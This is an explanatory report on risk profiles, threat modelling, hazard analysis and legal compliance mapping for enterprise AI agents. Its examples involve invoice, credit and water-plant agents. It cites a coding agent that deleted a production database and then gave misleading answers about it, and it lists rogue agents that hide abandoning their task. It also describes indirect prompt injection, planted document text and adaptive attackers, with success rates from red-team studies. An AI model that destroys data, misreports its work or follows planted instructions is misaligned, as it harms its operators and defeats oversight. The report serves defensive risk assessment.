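A floor is a requirement that an agent must meet however good its other results are. A task in *AGIBenchmark* (2026), a set of tests for agents, shows how strict such a requirement can be. An agent has to process six supplier invoices and may post only those that match fully. In one version, a correction to a goods receipt arrives during the task, so that an invoice no longer matches. In another, the system first reports a posting only as "submitted", so the agent has to check the ledger for the true result. To pass, the agent must post exactly the right invoices and list exactly the right discrepancies. An agent that handled five of the six invoices correctly would fail despite its high average.

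The new permission affects most of the table but adds no action class. The agent could already write internally (A5) and move funds (A9). It can now combine the two by replacing a supplier's bank account in the register and then paying money into the new one. The clerk's approval offers little protection, because the account on the screen matches the register.

A criminal could exploit this with an email that claims a supplier has changed banks. IC3, the FBI's centre for reports of internet crime, recorded $3 billion in losses in 2025 from business email compromise, a type of fraud that often works this way. The simplest remedy is a credential that allows changes to addresses but not to bank details. The insurer would still have to update the profile, but the clerk could rely on the register again.

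The insurer shouldn't expect the model to compensate for a missing control. In *AURA-Eval*, Shang, Androna and colleagues (2026) took 157 records of agents at work and varied one feature of the situation at a time, such as how many people an action would affect. They asked 20 models for the next step and had a panel of AI judges, checked against human ratings, decide whether it was safe. When they removed the chance to review an action before it took effect, 52.3% of previously safe cases became unsafe. The models may not have behaved worse, since removing the review can make the same step unsafe. But a model that noticed the change could have asked for confirmation.

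### Why a platform needs its own profile

An overly broad permission does more damage if it comes from a shared platform's template. One of Stripe's platforms connects a single agent service to more than a thousand skills and tools, which teams keep changing. An ordinary profile of such a platform would be too general to rule anything out, because the tools differ from session to session and the domain is open. Profiles of individual agents would also fail to show how far a fault in the template had spread. If the template wrongly let every finance agent edit bank details, no single profile would show that all of them were affected.

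The ceiling in Hsu and colleagues' Platform Baseline Profile therefore applies to every session, and a single session that breaks it disproves the whole claim. No session may exceed a stated autonomy tier without passing a defined check, use a forbidden class of action or reach data outside its authorised context. Software must make the forbidden actions unavailable, because a written policy against them is not enough. The platform must also keep a closed list of approved tools, track versions, work out which profiles each change affects, and permanently record what every session could do.

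If the insurer's agent runs on such a platform, the agent's profile lists the platform's profile as its parent and includes the platform's controls in its envelope. The insurer can then generate the agent's basic profile largely from recorded settings. If the parent profile becomes invalid, so does the agent's. The parent profile covers only containment, so it provides no evidence that the agent matches invoices correctly.

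Splitting a job between agents creates a similar problem. *Autonomous Event-Driven Multi-Agent Orchestration for Enterprise AI at Scale* (2026) describes a business platform with separate agents for reading invoices, validating them, finding duplicates, proposing payments and making them. Together, such agents can turn an email into a payment even if no single agent can do the whole job. The draft requires the profile of a multi-agent system to cover these combined actions and the points where someone can stop them.

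The approach works best for firms that can list their tools in advance. Hsu and colleagues concede that firms with many old systems may find this hard, and they ask for comments on whether to accommodate them or record the missing list as a gap. Recording a gap seems safer, because a ceiling is of little use if nobody knows which tools it covers.

### What the profile leaves out

The draft covers operational reliability. It leaves fairness, explainability, data governance, consumer compliance and the adequacy of cybersecurity to other frameworks, although evidence from a profile may help with them. This keeps the claim narrow enough to test, but an agent with a valid profile can still treat people badly.

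The invoice agent might, for example, struggle to read handwritten invoices from small suppliers and send many of them to a slow manual queue. Small firms would then wait weeks longer for their money than large ones, even though the agent never paid the wrong amount and met every floor. Its log could record which documents it read and which tools it used, but that might not explain to a supplier why the agent held an invoice back.

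The action classes have a similar gap on security. Their table treats reversibility as "not applicable" to reading, and a footnote excludes leaks and thefts that result from cyber vulnerabilities. If an attacker used the agent's account to copy every supplier's bank details, the action class would still be A1. The modifier for sensitive data would indicate the stakes, but not the quality of the defences.

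Other frameworks fill some of these gaps. The ten categories in Galdon Clavell and colleagues' taxonomy include fairness, explainability and security. *Toward Pre-Deployment Assurance for Enterprise AI Agents* includes legal rules in an agent's limits, so a run complies only if every step is permitted, stays in the domain and breaks no rule.

Khlaaf (2023), in *Toward Comprehensive Risk Assessments and Assurance of AI-Based Systems*, would widen the domain to include the people involved, the parts of the system through which harm can arise, protected characteristics such as race and disability, and the assets at stake. Assessors would have to consider every category, even one that doesn't seem to pose a risk. One of her examples is a skin-cancer classifier that is more likely to miss cancer on non-white skin because its training data underrepresents some groups. Checking the classifier's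 permissions would not reveal this problem.

### From a profile to a risk analysis

Even with these additions, the insurer would know more about its agent's limits than about its risks. Khlaaf defines a hazard as a condition that can lead to harm, and a risk as the combination of a hazard's severity and likelihood. The insurer therefore needs to work through specific harm scenarios.

The diverted payment is one risk, and another involves no attacker. *TRACE* (2026) gives the example of an agent that checks a $45,000 consulting invoice against an outdated payment procedure. The agent can't detect the problem because, as far as it can tell, it is following the rules. A genuine supplier could also overcharge or bill twice. *Agentic Commerce Bench* (2026) notes that identity checks don't help with this kind of fraud, because the party that causes the loss is authorised. The supplier register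 would not prevent either problem.

The insurer has to estimate how likely each scenario is. A small chance of error adds up over many steps. If each step had an independent 1-in-100,000 chance of causing harm and each invoice took 20 steps, each invoice would have about a 0.02% chance of causing harm. Over 5,000 invoices, the chance of at least one harmful error would be about 63%. *Agentic AI Systems and Financial Stability, From Model Risk to Systemic Risk* (2026) recommends counting risk per step this way, but warns that the rates are hard to estimate. Harmful actions are rare, and attackers try to act in ways that past experience doesn't predict.

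The same paper multiplies the probability of harm by its severity and by the exposure, which is how much the agent's actions can reach. Exposure includes permissions that nobody normally uses, since an attacker might use them. If a diversion could continue for two days, the insurer could lose up to $200,000 under its daily limit. If the insurer has a 50% chance of noticing in time to act, and would then recover 60% of the money, it can expect to recover 30% and lose $140,000.

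If this happened once in fifty years, the average loss would be only $2,800 a year. That figure may help set a budget, but it doesn't show how large the single loss would be. It could also be too low, because a skilled attacker may delete logs and move money quickly, so the largest losses may be the least likely to be detected.

Severity ratings involve judgement, and the people who make them may want the agent approved. *Recursive Governance* (2026) has the business owner score an agent's potential harm from 1 to 10 and requires the chief risk officer to countersign. *agent-risk* (2026), a framework for assessing changes to agents, recommends fixing the definition of loss and the decision rule before anyone sees the results. Fixing them in advance seems the stronger safeguard, since a second signature does little if both people already know which score would get the agent approved.

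The rating also has to suit the type of harm. For leaks of personal data, Galdon Clavell and colleagues give their worst severity grade once a model reveals details from its current conversation in 60% of trials. The threshold is 30% for details memorised in training, because the user doesn't know about the exposure. But these grades already reflect the failure rate, so the insurer shouldn't multiply them by that rate again.

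The time available to intervene can matter more than any of these estimates. The 4 p.m. queue gives staff hours to catch a mistake made in the morning, but only minutes to catch one made at 3:50. If the insurer switched to instant payments, that time would disappear even if the agent's tier, actions and approval step stayed the same. A risk analysis should compare the time before the money leaves with the time a person needs to notice the problem, understand it and stop the payment. The insurer's bank may not reliably stop a mistaken payment either. *Banks aren't ready for AI agents moving money, experts warn* (Pape, 2026) reports two industry leaders' view that banks' fraud and identity controls weren't built for software that acts as the customer.

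Finally, the analysis should identify who would bear the loss. Lichtenberg (2026), in Fortune, imagines an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but loses it on an unauthorised bet, and reports that nobody currently has to pay the user back. If a payment is diverted, the insurer might have to pay twice, because the real supplier has still not been paid. If the agent wrongly holds back a small supplier's invoice, the supplier bears the loss, while the insurer loses nothing and may even earn some interest. Counting only the insurer's losses would therefore put this harm at zero.

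## How is a threat model made for a particular sector?

To make a threat model, a team traces how information reaches an agent and what the agent does with it, looks for ways someone could exploit this to cause harm, and ranks them by how bad the harm would be. The method is much the same for a bank, a hospital and a water plant. The sector mostly affects what the team protects and how it ranks the dangers, and general lists of AI threats help little with either.

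### From a diagram to a ranking

Guda and colleagues, for example, deployed agents that check credit applicants' identities and settle about four in five cases automatically on the same day. A corrupted document could therefore take effect before any employee reads it.

The team first draws the data flows. An applicant uploads a document, software extracts the fields the lender needs, and the agents compare them with the lender's policies and produce a decision.

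The team then marks each point where trust changes because information from someone outside the lender's control enters a system the lender relies on. The upload is an obvious one. The extraction step is easier to overlook because the model in this deployment never sees the raw document. But Guda and colleagues point out that a crafted value in an extracted field can still reach the model, and by then it looks like the lender's own data.

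The next step is to identify the assets and actors. The lender wants to protect its money, its applicants' personal data and the accuracy of its decisions. If an impostor applies, the person being impersonated could also be harmed, even though the diagram doesn't include them. The actors include applicants, impostors, software vendors and the employees who edit the policies.

For each flow, the team asks how an actor could harm an asset. Microsoft's STRIDE method lists six kinds of threat to consider: spoofing (posing as someone else), tampering, repudiation (denying an action), information disclosure, denial of service and elevation of privilege. *Agentic AI Threat Modeling Framework* (Huang, 2025) compares STRIDE with other established methods. OCTAVE starts from an organisation's critical assets, PASTA puts more weight on the attacker's motives, and Trike combines stakeholders, assets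 and allowed actions with data-flow diagrams. Huang finds all of them useful but incomplete for AI agents, because they don't cover poisoned training data or an agent's unpredictable choices.

The team should write down each path in full, from the uploaded document to the opened account. *From Agent Failure Paths to Quantified Residual Risk* (2026) compares agents in banking and warehouse robotics and concludes that failures in both depend on the path and that fixed risk scores miss the trust boundaries along it.

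Finally, the team ranks the routes. Huang scores likelihood and impact together, but there is a good case for sorting by impact first, because estimates of how often an attack works go out of date quickly, while the harm from opening an account in a stranger's name stays much the same. Galdon Clavell and colleagues similarly grade each risk by its worst test result.

### What general catalogues supply

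A team that starts with a blank page will forget things. OWASP, a non-profit that publishes guidance on software security, released its Top 10 for Agentic Applications in December 2025 as a list of the most serious security risks for agents. More than 100 experts, researchers and practitioners contributed, according to OWASP (2025). Each entry suggests a question about the identity-checking agents:

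- **Agent goal hijack:** could text in a document change what the agent is trying to do?
- **Tool misuse:** could the agent use a legitimate tool harmfully, for example by emailing a file to the wrong person?
- **Identity and privilege abuse:** could it use credentials that belong to another task?
- **Supply chain vulnerabilities:** could an outside tool or model bring in malicious behaviour?
- **Unexpected code execution:** could a document lead the agent to run code?
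- **Memory and context poisoning:** could false text stay in the policy store and affect later applicants?
- **Insecure communication between agents:** could someone forge a message from another agent?
- **Cascading failures:** could one wrong result set off others?
- **Exploitation of human trust:** could a confident summary persuade a reviewer to approve a bad case?
- **Rogue agents:** could the agent abandon its task and conceal this?

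Sotiropoulos, Katz and Del Rosario (2025), in *OWASP Top 10 for Agentic Applications*, write that these risks are not theoretical. They name an incident or a demonstrated exploit for six of the ten. In one incident, a coding agent from the company Replit deleted a production database and then gave misleading answers about it. They give no such examples for privilege abuse, forged messages, cascading failures or misplaced trust, so their evidence for those four is thinner.

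MAESTRO, Huang's own framework, sorts threats by where they enter the system. Its seven layers are the foundation model, data operations, agent frameworks, deployment infrastructure, evaluation and monitoring, security and compliance, and the wider ecosystem of agents and users. The team lists the threats to each layer, then looks for attacks that cross layers. In Huang's example, an attacker breaks into the infrastructure and uses that access to plant false data in the agent's data store, which corrupts the model at its next update. A different team might look after each of those three layers, and each could fail to see the full route.

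*Securing Agentic AI* (Zambare, Thanikella and Liu, 2025) applied the seven layers to a prototype agent that monitors computer networks. The layers are still changing. In June, the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry group, released *MAESTRO v2* (2026) for open review, with ten layers.

### Three misleading documents

Catalogues leave out most of what distinguishes one sector from another. Suppose three agents each read a document containing misleading text. The first checks the identity of a loan applicant. The second reads referral letters from family doctors and decides how urgently a hospital should see each patient. The third reads the maintenance log at a water plant and closes repair orders, including one for a relief valve, which opens when the pressure in a vessel gets too high.

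An impostor might alter a loan document to get credit, a patient might alter a letter to be seen sooner, and a contractor might alter a record to make a skipped repair look finished. OWASP's list would classify an instruction hidden in any of these documents as agent goal hijack, although the consequences would be very different.

| | Loan document | Referral letter | Maintenance log |
|---|---|---|---|
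| Action it could trigger | Agent accepts a false identity and the lender opens an account | Agent gives a referral the wrong urgency | Agent closes the order for a faulty relief valve |
| Time to notice | Weeks or months, when the real person receives a bill | Days or weeks, when a patient calls or gets sicker | Perhaps only when the pressure rises, leaving seconds |
| Can people undo it? | They can close the account and correct the records, but may not recover the money | They can change the booking but can't restore lost treatment time | They can reopen the order, but only before an accident |
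| Who suffers | The lender and the person whose name the impostor used | A patient who waits too long, possibly not the one in the letter | Nearby workers, and customers who lose their water supply |

To fill in this table, a team needs people who know the sector. A security engineer might not list a place in a queue as an asset, or know how long a patient with suspected cancer can wait. MAESTRO includes impact assessment but leaves the team to work out what the impact would be. It has one general entry for weaknesses in industry-specific agents, and its entry on breaking regulations covers only agents that do security work. A lender would have to add that a corrupted decision can also make its rejection letter unlawful.

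Deadlines also affect the choice of controls. If the loan agent flags a document as suspicious, it can hold the case until an employee has time to look. Holding every suspicious letter at a hospital could delay an urgent patient, so the hospital's agent should send doubtful cases to a nurse straight away. At the water plant, the team would probably rank the valve first, even though an accident is unlikely, and require a physical test before anyone closes the order.

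### How often does prompt injection work?

All three documents would contain indirect prompt injections, which are malicious instructions placed in material the agent reads. These are harder to resist than attacks typed into the chat. TechRepublic's *OpenAI’s GPT-5.6 Tests Show Prompt-Injection Gains and Agent Risks* (2026) reports that direct attacks on GPT-5.6 Sol succeeded about 0.05% of the time, while indirect ones succeeded 3.77% of the time on average. Across tests in 2026, success rates ranged from well under 1% to more than 50%, depending mainly on the attacker and the safeguards.

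The security company Gray Swan tested indirect attacks in a public competition. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports that 464 people made about 272,000 attempts against 13 models, and 8,648 of those attempts succeeded. Participants controlled one piece of outside content, such as an email or a file, and tried to make the agent take a specified harmful action. In most scenarios, an attack counted as successful only if the agent's final reply also gave the user no sign of it, so an employee who read only that reply would have had little chance of noticing.

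Attacks succeeded against every model, at rates ranging from 0.5% for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5% for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Agents that called tools were the most vulnerable, at 4.82%, compared with 3.13% for agents that operated a computer screen and 2.51% for coding agents. The tool-use scenarios mixed finance and healthcare with online shopping and home automation, so 4.82% is not a rate for any one sector. Models that scored higher on a hard science test were not reliably more resistant to attack.

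Dziemian and colleagues treat their rates as an upper bound for single-turn attacks, because participants could see the earlier conversation and knew which action to aim for, while a real attacker would usually have to guess. But participants could not adapt an attack over several exchanges with the agent, as a persistent fraudster might.

Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, published several tests of Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

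| Test | Without added safeguards | With added safeguards |
|---|---|---|
| Fixed set of attacks, one attempt | 0.1% | Not reported |
| Operating a screen, attacker that adapts | 0.07% | 0.07% |
| Web browsing, attacks developed on an older model | 2.64% | 0% |
| Coding, attacker that adapts | 9.26% | 2.05% |
| Coding, stronger attacker that adapts | 56.87% | 12.80% |

The fixed set contains 1,804 attacks across 37 scenarios, drawn from Gray Swan's competitions. With 15 attempts, the chance that at least one attack worked rose to 1.0%, compared with 9.2% for the best model from another developer and 24% to 53% for most of the others. In the coding tests, the attacker was software that had practised on the same 40 scenarios and got 200 attempts at each. The added safeguards check tool results for suspicious content before the model acts on them and, in the browsing test, also block dangerous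 actions.

The stronger attacker succeeded in 38 of the 40 coding scenarios, and in 36 even with safeguards. Anthropic calls this a stress test and does not expect real attackers to have such advantages. Anthropic's filters for cybersecurity content had redirected about 64% of the requests to an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, and every successful attack came through that model. None of the 2,826 requests that Fable 5.1 answered itself led to a successful attack. An organisation that recorded only "Fable 5.1" in a coding agent's risk profile could therefore overlook the older model, where the attacks succeeded.

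A team that uses such rates should ask how many attempts its own attackers would get. An impostor can apply to many lenders from home, but a contractor who writes in a plant's log might be caught after one strange entry.

Prompt-injection tests measure whether an agent follows planted instructions. If the log states that the valve passed its test, there is no instruction to resist. An agent that followed 0% of planted instructions in every test could still accept the entry and close the order. The entry could be false even if the contractor is honest, because a tired technician could test one valve and record the result under another.

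### Harm without an attacker

Threat modelling starts from people who might attack a system, so it can easily miss accidents, such as a mistake by a tired technician. In hazard analysis, analysts start from the harm and look for what could lead to it, whether or not anyone intends it. One widely used method is System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which engineers apply in aviation and to self-driving vehicles.

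STPA describes a system as a set of controllers that act on a process and receive feedback from it, as *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) explains. At the water plant, the agent is a controller, closing an order is one of its control actions, and the log is its feedback. The analysis proceeds in four steps:

1. **Losses:** name the outcomes that nobody can accept, such as an injured worker.
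2. **Hazards:** identify the states that could lead to a loss in bad conditions, such as a vessel under pressure without a working relief valve.
3. **Unsafe control actions:** find the actions that could create such a state.
4. **Constraints:** turn these findings into rules, such as "the vessel must not operate until someone has tested the valve".

An action can be unsafe in four ways. The agent might close the order when the valve is faulty, fail to open an order when a repair is due, act too late or in the wrong sequence, or end a temporary shutdown too soon. A team that thinks only about what an attacker could make the agent do can easily overlook a failure to act. *Uncertainty-aware AI-enabled framework for predicting hydrogen dispersion in confined spaces* (2026) also stresses that unsafe or missing control actions can cause accidents, as can broken parts.

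*Towards Verifiably Safe Tool Use for LLM Agents* (Doshi, Hong and colleagues, 2026) adapts the method to agents, using an example in which every tool works correctly. A calendar agent can list events, change them and send emails. Its user books an appointment to treat a sexually transmitted disease, which clashes with a work meeting. The agent moves the meeting as it should, but its email to the colleague reveals the reason. The leak came from a combination of steps that are harmless separately, without any attack on the agent.

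To find such problems in advance, Doshi and colleagues list everyone the agent affects, ask what each person values, and turn each value into a possible loss. The user values privacy, so one loss is a leak. The colleague values prompt notice, so another is a missed update. The resulting requirements are that the emails leave out private details and that everyone invited hears about a change promptly. A team that thought only about leaks might have blocked the emails, which would have caused people to miss updates.

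Doshi and colleagues then made the requirements precise enough for software to check and built a formal model of the agent's possible steps. The checking software quickly found sequences that leaked private data when the rules were left out, but after checking all sequences up to a set length with the rules in place, it found none. This is strong evidence about the design, but it depends on every piece of data having the correct privacy label, and the researchers had not yet built the software to enforce the rules on a live agent.

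The two approaches overlap. STPA can include an attacker as one cause of an unsafe action, and some of OWASP's risks need no attacker. In *Agentic Security*, Sotiropoulos (2026) gives the example of an agent that mistakes normal network traffic for an attack, after which other agents shut down services. A team that uses only one approach is likely to miss some risks. Of the three negative results that Guda and colleagues report from their deployment, two were found through internal audit or normal operation rather than simulated attacks. Hazard analysis alone may underestimate deliberate acts, for example by treating a false log entry as a rare accident when a contractor has a reason to write one every week.

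AI tools can help with the analysis, but they need checking too. *Who Analyses the Analyser?* (2026) applies STPA to software that uses language models to draft hazard analyses. The hazards include a tampered system description that steers the results and a report that goes out with unresolved errors. At the water plant, the same contractor might supply both the log and the description of the equipment, so staff should check the description against the plant itself.

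A risk profile needs the results of both analyses because they lead to different entries. For the water plant, the threat model would add a prohibited action, closing a safety-related order based only on the log, and would give testers misleading log entries to try. The hazard analysis would add required actions, such as opening an order within an hour of a failed test and alerting staff if test results stop arriving. The profile that Hsu and colleagues propose lists permitted and prohibited actions but has no separate field for required ones. The plant could record these as floors. An agent would then fail if it left a broken valve off the repair list, even if it never did anything dangerous.

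## How does a legal duty become a requirement on an agent?

A legal duty becomes a requirement on an agent when someone restates it as a condition the agent could fail in a test. Compliance mapping does this for each duty, then adds a control, a record and an accountable person. It starts from a legal text, unlike a threat model or a hazard analysis, so it can produce requirements that bind an organisation even if nobody attacks the agent and nothing breaks.

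Laws often don't specify what a duty means for an agent's tool calls and retrieved documents, so whoever maps the duty to requirements has to decide, and may misinterpret it.

### A refused credit application

The Equal Credit Opportunity Act (ECOA) and Regulation B, which implements it, require US lenders to give accurate reasons when they refuse credit. Guda and colleagues quote the rules' requirement that these reasons "accurately describe the factors actually considered or scored".

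For example, an agent handling a loan application retrieves a credit report, extracts the applicant's income from a payslip and looks up the lender's policy. Debt payments take up 47% of the applicant's income, above the policy's limit of 43%. The lender refuses the loan and gives excessive debt as the reason.

| Link in the chain | For this refusal |
|---|---|
| Legal text | Regulation B: the stated reasons must describe the factors the lender used |
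| Testable requirement | From the case number alone, an auditor can find every document and agent step behind the refusal, and they match the letter |
| Control | Software rejects any tool call without a case number and holds the letter if the record has a gap |
| Record | Credit report, payslip fields, policy version, calculation, tool calls, decision and letter |
| Accountable person | The head of credit compliance, who can stop the letters |

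An auditor could test the requirement by trying to reconstruct twenty past refusals from the record. The lender would fail if the agent had opened two versions of the policy and the record didn't show which one it applied. It would also fail if one agent had fetched the credit report, another had summarised it, and the record didn't link the two steps. Guda and colleagues had to record the messages between agents in their own system because logs of the separate model calls could not show which document had contributed which factor.

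Even a complete record shows only what the agent read, but the legal question is what the lender relied on. Asking the model for its reasons doesn't settle this. *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* (Reed, Austria and colleagues, 2026) warns that a language model will produce a plausible explanation that has no necessary connection with the truth. A lender can avoid much of the problem by leaving the final comparison, such as 47% against 43%, to a fixed rule, because it then knows why it refused. If a model instead reads the whole file and returns "refuse", the lender can list the inputs but may not know which of them mattered.

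The map should also cite binding law where it can. In 2023 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, a US regulator, issued guidance that lenders using AI could pick reasons for denying credit from the standard checklist only if those were the real reasons. The bureau withdrew the guidance in May 2025, but the duty itself is in Regulation B, and the bureau's 2026 amendments left that part unchanged. A lender that deleted the requirement along with the guidance would have made a mistake.

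### Six threats and five invariants

Guda and colleagues reduce the duties on their credit agents to five "control invariants", which are properties that must hold in every case:

- **C1, continuity:** every step carries the same case number.
- **C2, least privilege:** the agent uses only the tools allowed for its role and task.
- **C3, current policy:** the agent applies the approved policy version now in force.
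- **C4, redaction:** no raw document or identifying personal data reaches the model.
- **C5, reconstruction:** the case number is enough to recover the whole basis of the decision.

They derive these from six threats that security researchers already knew, by asking what the law adds to each.

| Threat | What the law adds | Invariants | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Prompt injection | The rejection letter may give false reasons | C4, C5 | A false value produces an outcome that fits the policy |
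| Identity and authorisation | The lender must trace each decision to its maker | C1, C2 | Someone gave the agent the wrong role |
| Missing audit trail | The gap is a breach even without an attack | C1, C5 | The log omits a field that mattered |
| Tool abuse | The lender must show that the agent could not have exceeded its task | C2 | The agent misuses a tool it is allowed to use |
| Data location | Personal data may need to stay within a region | C4 | The redaction software itself runs outside the region |
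| Weak checkpoint for tool calls | Several laws depend on the same checkpoint | C2, C3, C5 | A call takes a route around it |

Guda and colleagues say that the invariants prevent the last five threats, within the limits in the final column. For prompt injection, they claim only that an audit comparing the recorded factors with the policy will detect a planted value if it leads to an outcome that departs from the policy. But if a doctored payslip lowers the debt figure from 47% to 40%, the agent approves the loan in line with the policy and the audit finds nothing wrong.

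### The theorem and its assumptions

To check the invariants, software fetches every event logged under a case number. Each event has a serial number, so a missing event leaves a gap in the numbering. The software then looks for an approved policy that was in force, at least one tool call, a final decision and a redaction record for every model call. It also checks that the agent had permission for each step. It returns COMPLETE, INCOMPLETE or FAILED. Only a COMPLETE case keeps its automated decision, and the rest go to a person.

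Guda and colleagues prove that, for any case c:

check(c) = COMPLETE if and only if C1(c), C2(c), C3(c), C4(c) and C5(c) all hold

The check therefore passes every compliant case and stops every other one. The proof is short, because the software tests the invariants one by one and withholds COMPLETE as soon as one fails. The five assumptions behind it are more informative:

1. Every tool call and model call passes through the checkpoint.
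2. The log has a field for everything the check needs.
3. The facts the check relies on are right, including staff roles, policy dates and the detection of personal data.
4. The extraction and redaction software runs where the data may lawfully be.
5. Nobody can alter or delete log entries.

Guda and colleagues expect the first assumption to fail most often in practice. If an engineer writes a script that queries the credit bureau directly, the query leaves no event and no gap, and the case can still be reported as COMPLETE. Even when all five assumptions hold, the theorem covers only whether the lender can reconstruct a decision, not whether the decision is right.

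Two of the invariants are also supposed to save money. With C1, an audit reads only the events of one case, so it doesn't slow down as the log grows. The argument for C2 is based on the limits that outside services set on requests. If a service accepts R requests per hour and each case needs d of them, the lender can handle at most R ÷ d cases per hour, and the service with the lowest R ÷ d sets the overall limit. A credit bureau that accepts 600 requests an hour allows 300 cases an hour if each needs two. Guda and colleagues argue that least privilege keeps d low. This is only partly true, because a list of allowed tools doesn't limit how many times an agent can call each one.

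### One deployment, three failures

Staff and a rules engine used to handle about 100 identity checks a day, which took a median of two to three days. In the new system, a coordinating agent runs four others in a fixed order to verify documents, fetch credit bureau data, check which bank-transfer policy applies and decide whether the applicant needs extra verification. The agents settle four in five cases the same day. The rest go to a person and can take up to a week, so some difficult cases may take longer than before.

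The first failure was the outdated policy, which monitoring missed and internal audit later found. The lender's compliance team had dropped an extra identity check for applicants above a certain credit score. The new version reached the policy store but waited there for a person to sign it off, so the agents kept applying the old one. This made the checks stricter than required, but it still exposed the lender to a complaint of unfair treatment. Guda and colleagues would now send affected cases to a person as soon as a newer version arrives. They inconsistently describe the sign-off step as both the cause of the failure and the remedy that followed it.

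This failure also shows how much the theorem depends on its third assumption. The old version still had its approval, so unless someone had entered its end date, C3 would have appeared to hold and the check would have passed every affected case.

The second failure was in the tools, whose designers had not allowed for a case number. The team had to change and retest each tool before auditors could trace a case. A lender that writes the requirement first can avoid this rework by specifying support for case numbers when it buys or builds a tool.

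The third has no technical fix. Applicants needed a working phone number and email address for security checks, and about one in nine had only one of the two. Those applicants never entered the pipeline, however creditworthy they were. If four in five of the remaining applicants got a same-day result, then about 71% of all applicants did. A separate route for people with only a phone number or only an email address would have cost more than the product could support.

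No law clearly defines what the lender owes these people. ECOA bans discrimination on listed grounds, which don't include lacking a second contact channel. The 2026 amendments to Regulation B also removed the "effects test", under which a neutral rule could count as discrimination because of its unequal results, though state laws may still apply. Compliance mapping would therefore produce no requirement here, so a risk profile has to identify this kind of harm through the hazard analysis.

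All this evidence comes from a single deployment, described by the people who built it. The operational and audit records are confidential, and the paper reports how fast the agents worked but not how often they were wrong. The published code passes tests of the theorem on randomly generated cases, but it runs on synthetic data and is not the production system. The reports of the three failures are more convincing than those of the successes, because the builders had little reason to exaggerate the failures.

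### Rules as proofs

In *Type-Checked Compliance*, Rashie and Rashi (2026) propose going further by expressing the rules themselves as mathematics in Lean 4, a programming language that can check proofs automatically.

A compliance officer writes a rule in English, such as a ban on trades above 10% of the firm's available daily capital. Aristotle, an AI system that specialises in proofs, translates the rule into Lean, and the firm stores the result. When an agent proposes a trade, software extracts its size and the firm's current capital, and Lean checks whether the trade obeys the rule. If the firm has $40 million available, the limit is $4 million. An order for 50,000 shares at $200 each would cost $10 million, so the proof fails and the software blocks the order, regardless of the agent's reasoning or any prompt injection that influenced it.

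The paper presents a design and a roadmap but reports no tests. Its figure of 5 microseconds per check comes from Amazon's work on Cedar, a language for access rules. Rashie and Rashi consider the translation from English the main weakness. Lean can confirm that a trade satisfies the stored rule, but not that the stored rule is the one the officer meant. For example, "available daily capital" might mean the amount at the start of the day or the amount left after earlier trades, and Lean would accept either version. Under the first, an agent could make ten trades of $4 million and spend all the capital. Rashie and Rashi propose to run the system silently at first and compare its verdicts with those of human reviewers, which might expose such errors.

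Legal duties translate well into requirements on an agent when they consist of numbers, dates, lists or a fixed order, such as a cap on order size or a minimum time for keeping logs. A duty of accuracy translates only in part, because software can prove that the reasons in a letter match the record but not that a payslip was genuine.

Legal duties that depend on judgement are the hardest to turn into requirements on an agent. The US market-access rule that Rashie and Rashi want to satisfy requires controls "reasonably designed" to manage risk. Whether a 10% cap is reasonable depends on the firm and its markets, so proving that a trade stays under the cap doesn't show that the cap is reasonable. Their promise of a firm "absolutely impervious to regulatory violations" is therefore far too strong. For duties like this, the map should name the person who makes the judgement and record their reasons.

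Explaining refusals is another difficulty. Rashie and Rashi propose using a language model to translate a failed proof into a plain rejection letter, which could work when a rule caused the refusal. But an agent can also refuse an applicant without breaking any rule, in which case there is no failed proof to translate.

These maps also go out of date quickly. Rashie and Rashi's map includes the 2011 US guidance on banks' models, which regulators replaced the same month the paper appeared.

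### EU duties: logs, oversight and automated decisions

The EU AI Act has no separate category for agents. In *How are AI agents addressed within the AI Act?*, the European Commission says the Act's definitions are broad enough to cover them, but calls its thinking preliminary. The heaviest duties fall on "high-risk" systems, which include those that evaluate a person's creditworthiness but not those that only detect fraud.

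The European Commission's *Draft Commission guidelines on the classification of high-risk AI systems* (2026) classify a system by its intended purpose, so a lender can't avoid the high-risk class by adding a human reviewer, according to a summary by the law firm Arthur Cox. The draft also treats complex and agentic systems as a whole, so splitting a credit assessment among several agents probably wouldn't avoid it either.

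Article 12 of the act requires a high-risk system to be able to record events automatically throughout its lifetime, in enough detail to help people spot risks, notice substantial modifications and monitor its operation. The provider, meaning the company that develops the system, is responsible for this. The deployer, which uses the system, must keep the logs for at least six months under Article 26.

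Article 12 of the EU AI Act lists specific events to log only for certain biometric systems, so the makers of a credit agent have to decide which events to log. They could sensibly include tool calls, retrieved documents, handovers between agents and changes of model version. *EU AI Act Article 12 and the Interaction-Trace Gap* argues that such logs are not enough where people and AI share the work, because many failures come from unclear roles, poor delegation or weak oversight. A log might show that an employee approved a credit refusal but not whether she had opened the applicant's payslip.

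Article 14 requires human oversight in proportion to the system's risks, autonomy and context. The provider can build the oversight measures into the system or specify them for the deployer to carry out. Guda and colleagues take the article to mean that overseers must have real authority to halt the system. For the credit agent, a testable requirement might be that a named employee can stop all pending refusals within one minute. The lender could run a drill every quarter and keep the results. Article 26 requires overseers to have the necessary competence, training and authority, but the drill would not show whether the employee knows when to stop the agent.

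Human oversight also affects whether Article 22 of the GDPR, the EU's data protection law, applies. The article restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly serious effects. In the SCHUFA case, the EU's Court of Justice held that a credit score can itself be such a decision if a lender "draws strongly" on it. A human signature at the end may therefore not be enough to avoid the restriction. The same reasoning would probably apply to an agent whose recommendations staff almost always accept, which is another reason to check whether staff approve them reflexively. Where the law allows an automated refusal because it is necessary for a contract, the applicant can still ask for a person to intervene. The corresponding requirement is that a reviewer has the file and the power to reverse the result.

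Article 86 of the AI Act adds a right to an explanation of the system's role in a decision and the decision's main elements. This right applies only where other EU law doesn't already provide it, and AlgoSoc, a research programme on algorithms and society, argues that the GDPR takes precedence.

For providers that face several such laws at once, *AI Agents Under EU Law* (Nannini et al., 2026) recommends starting with an inventory of the agent's external actions, data flows, connected systems and affected people. The provider can then work out which laws each action triggers. Most of this inventory belongs in a risk profile anyway. The paper also concludes that a high-risk agent cannot currently meet the act's requirements if its behaviour drifts in ways that nobody can trace. A log of single decisions may not reveal such drift, so someone has to compare the agent's behaviour over time.

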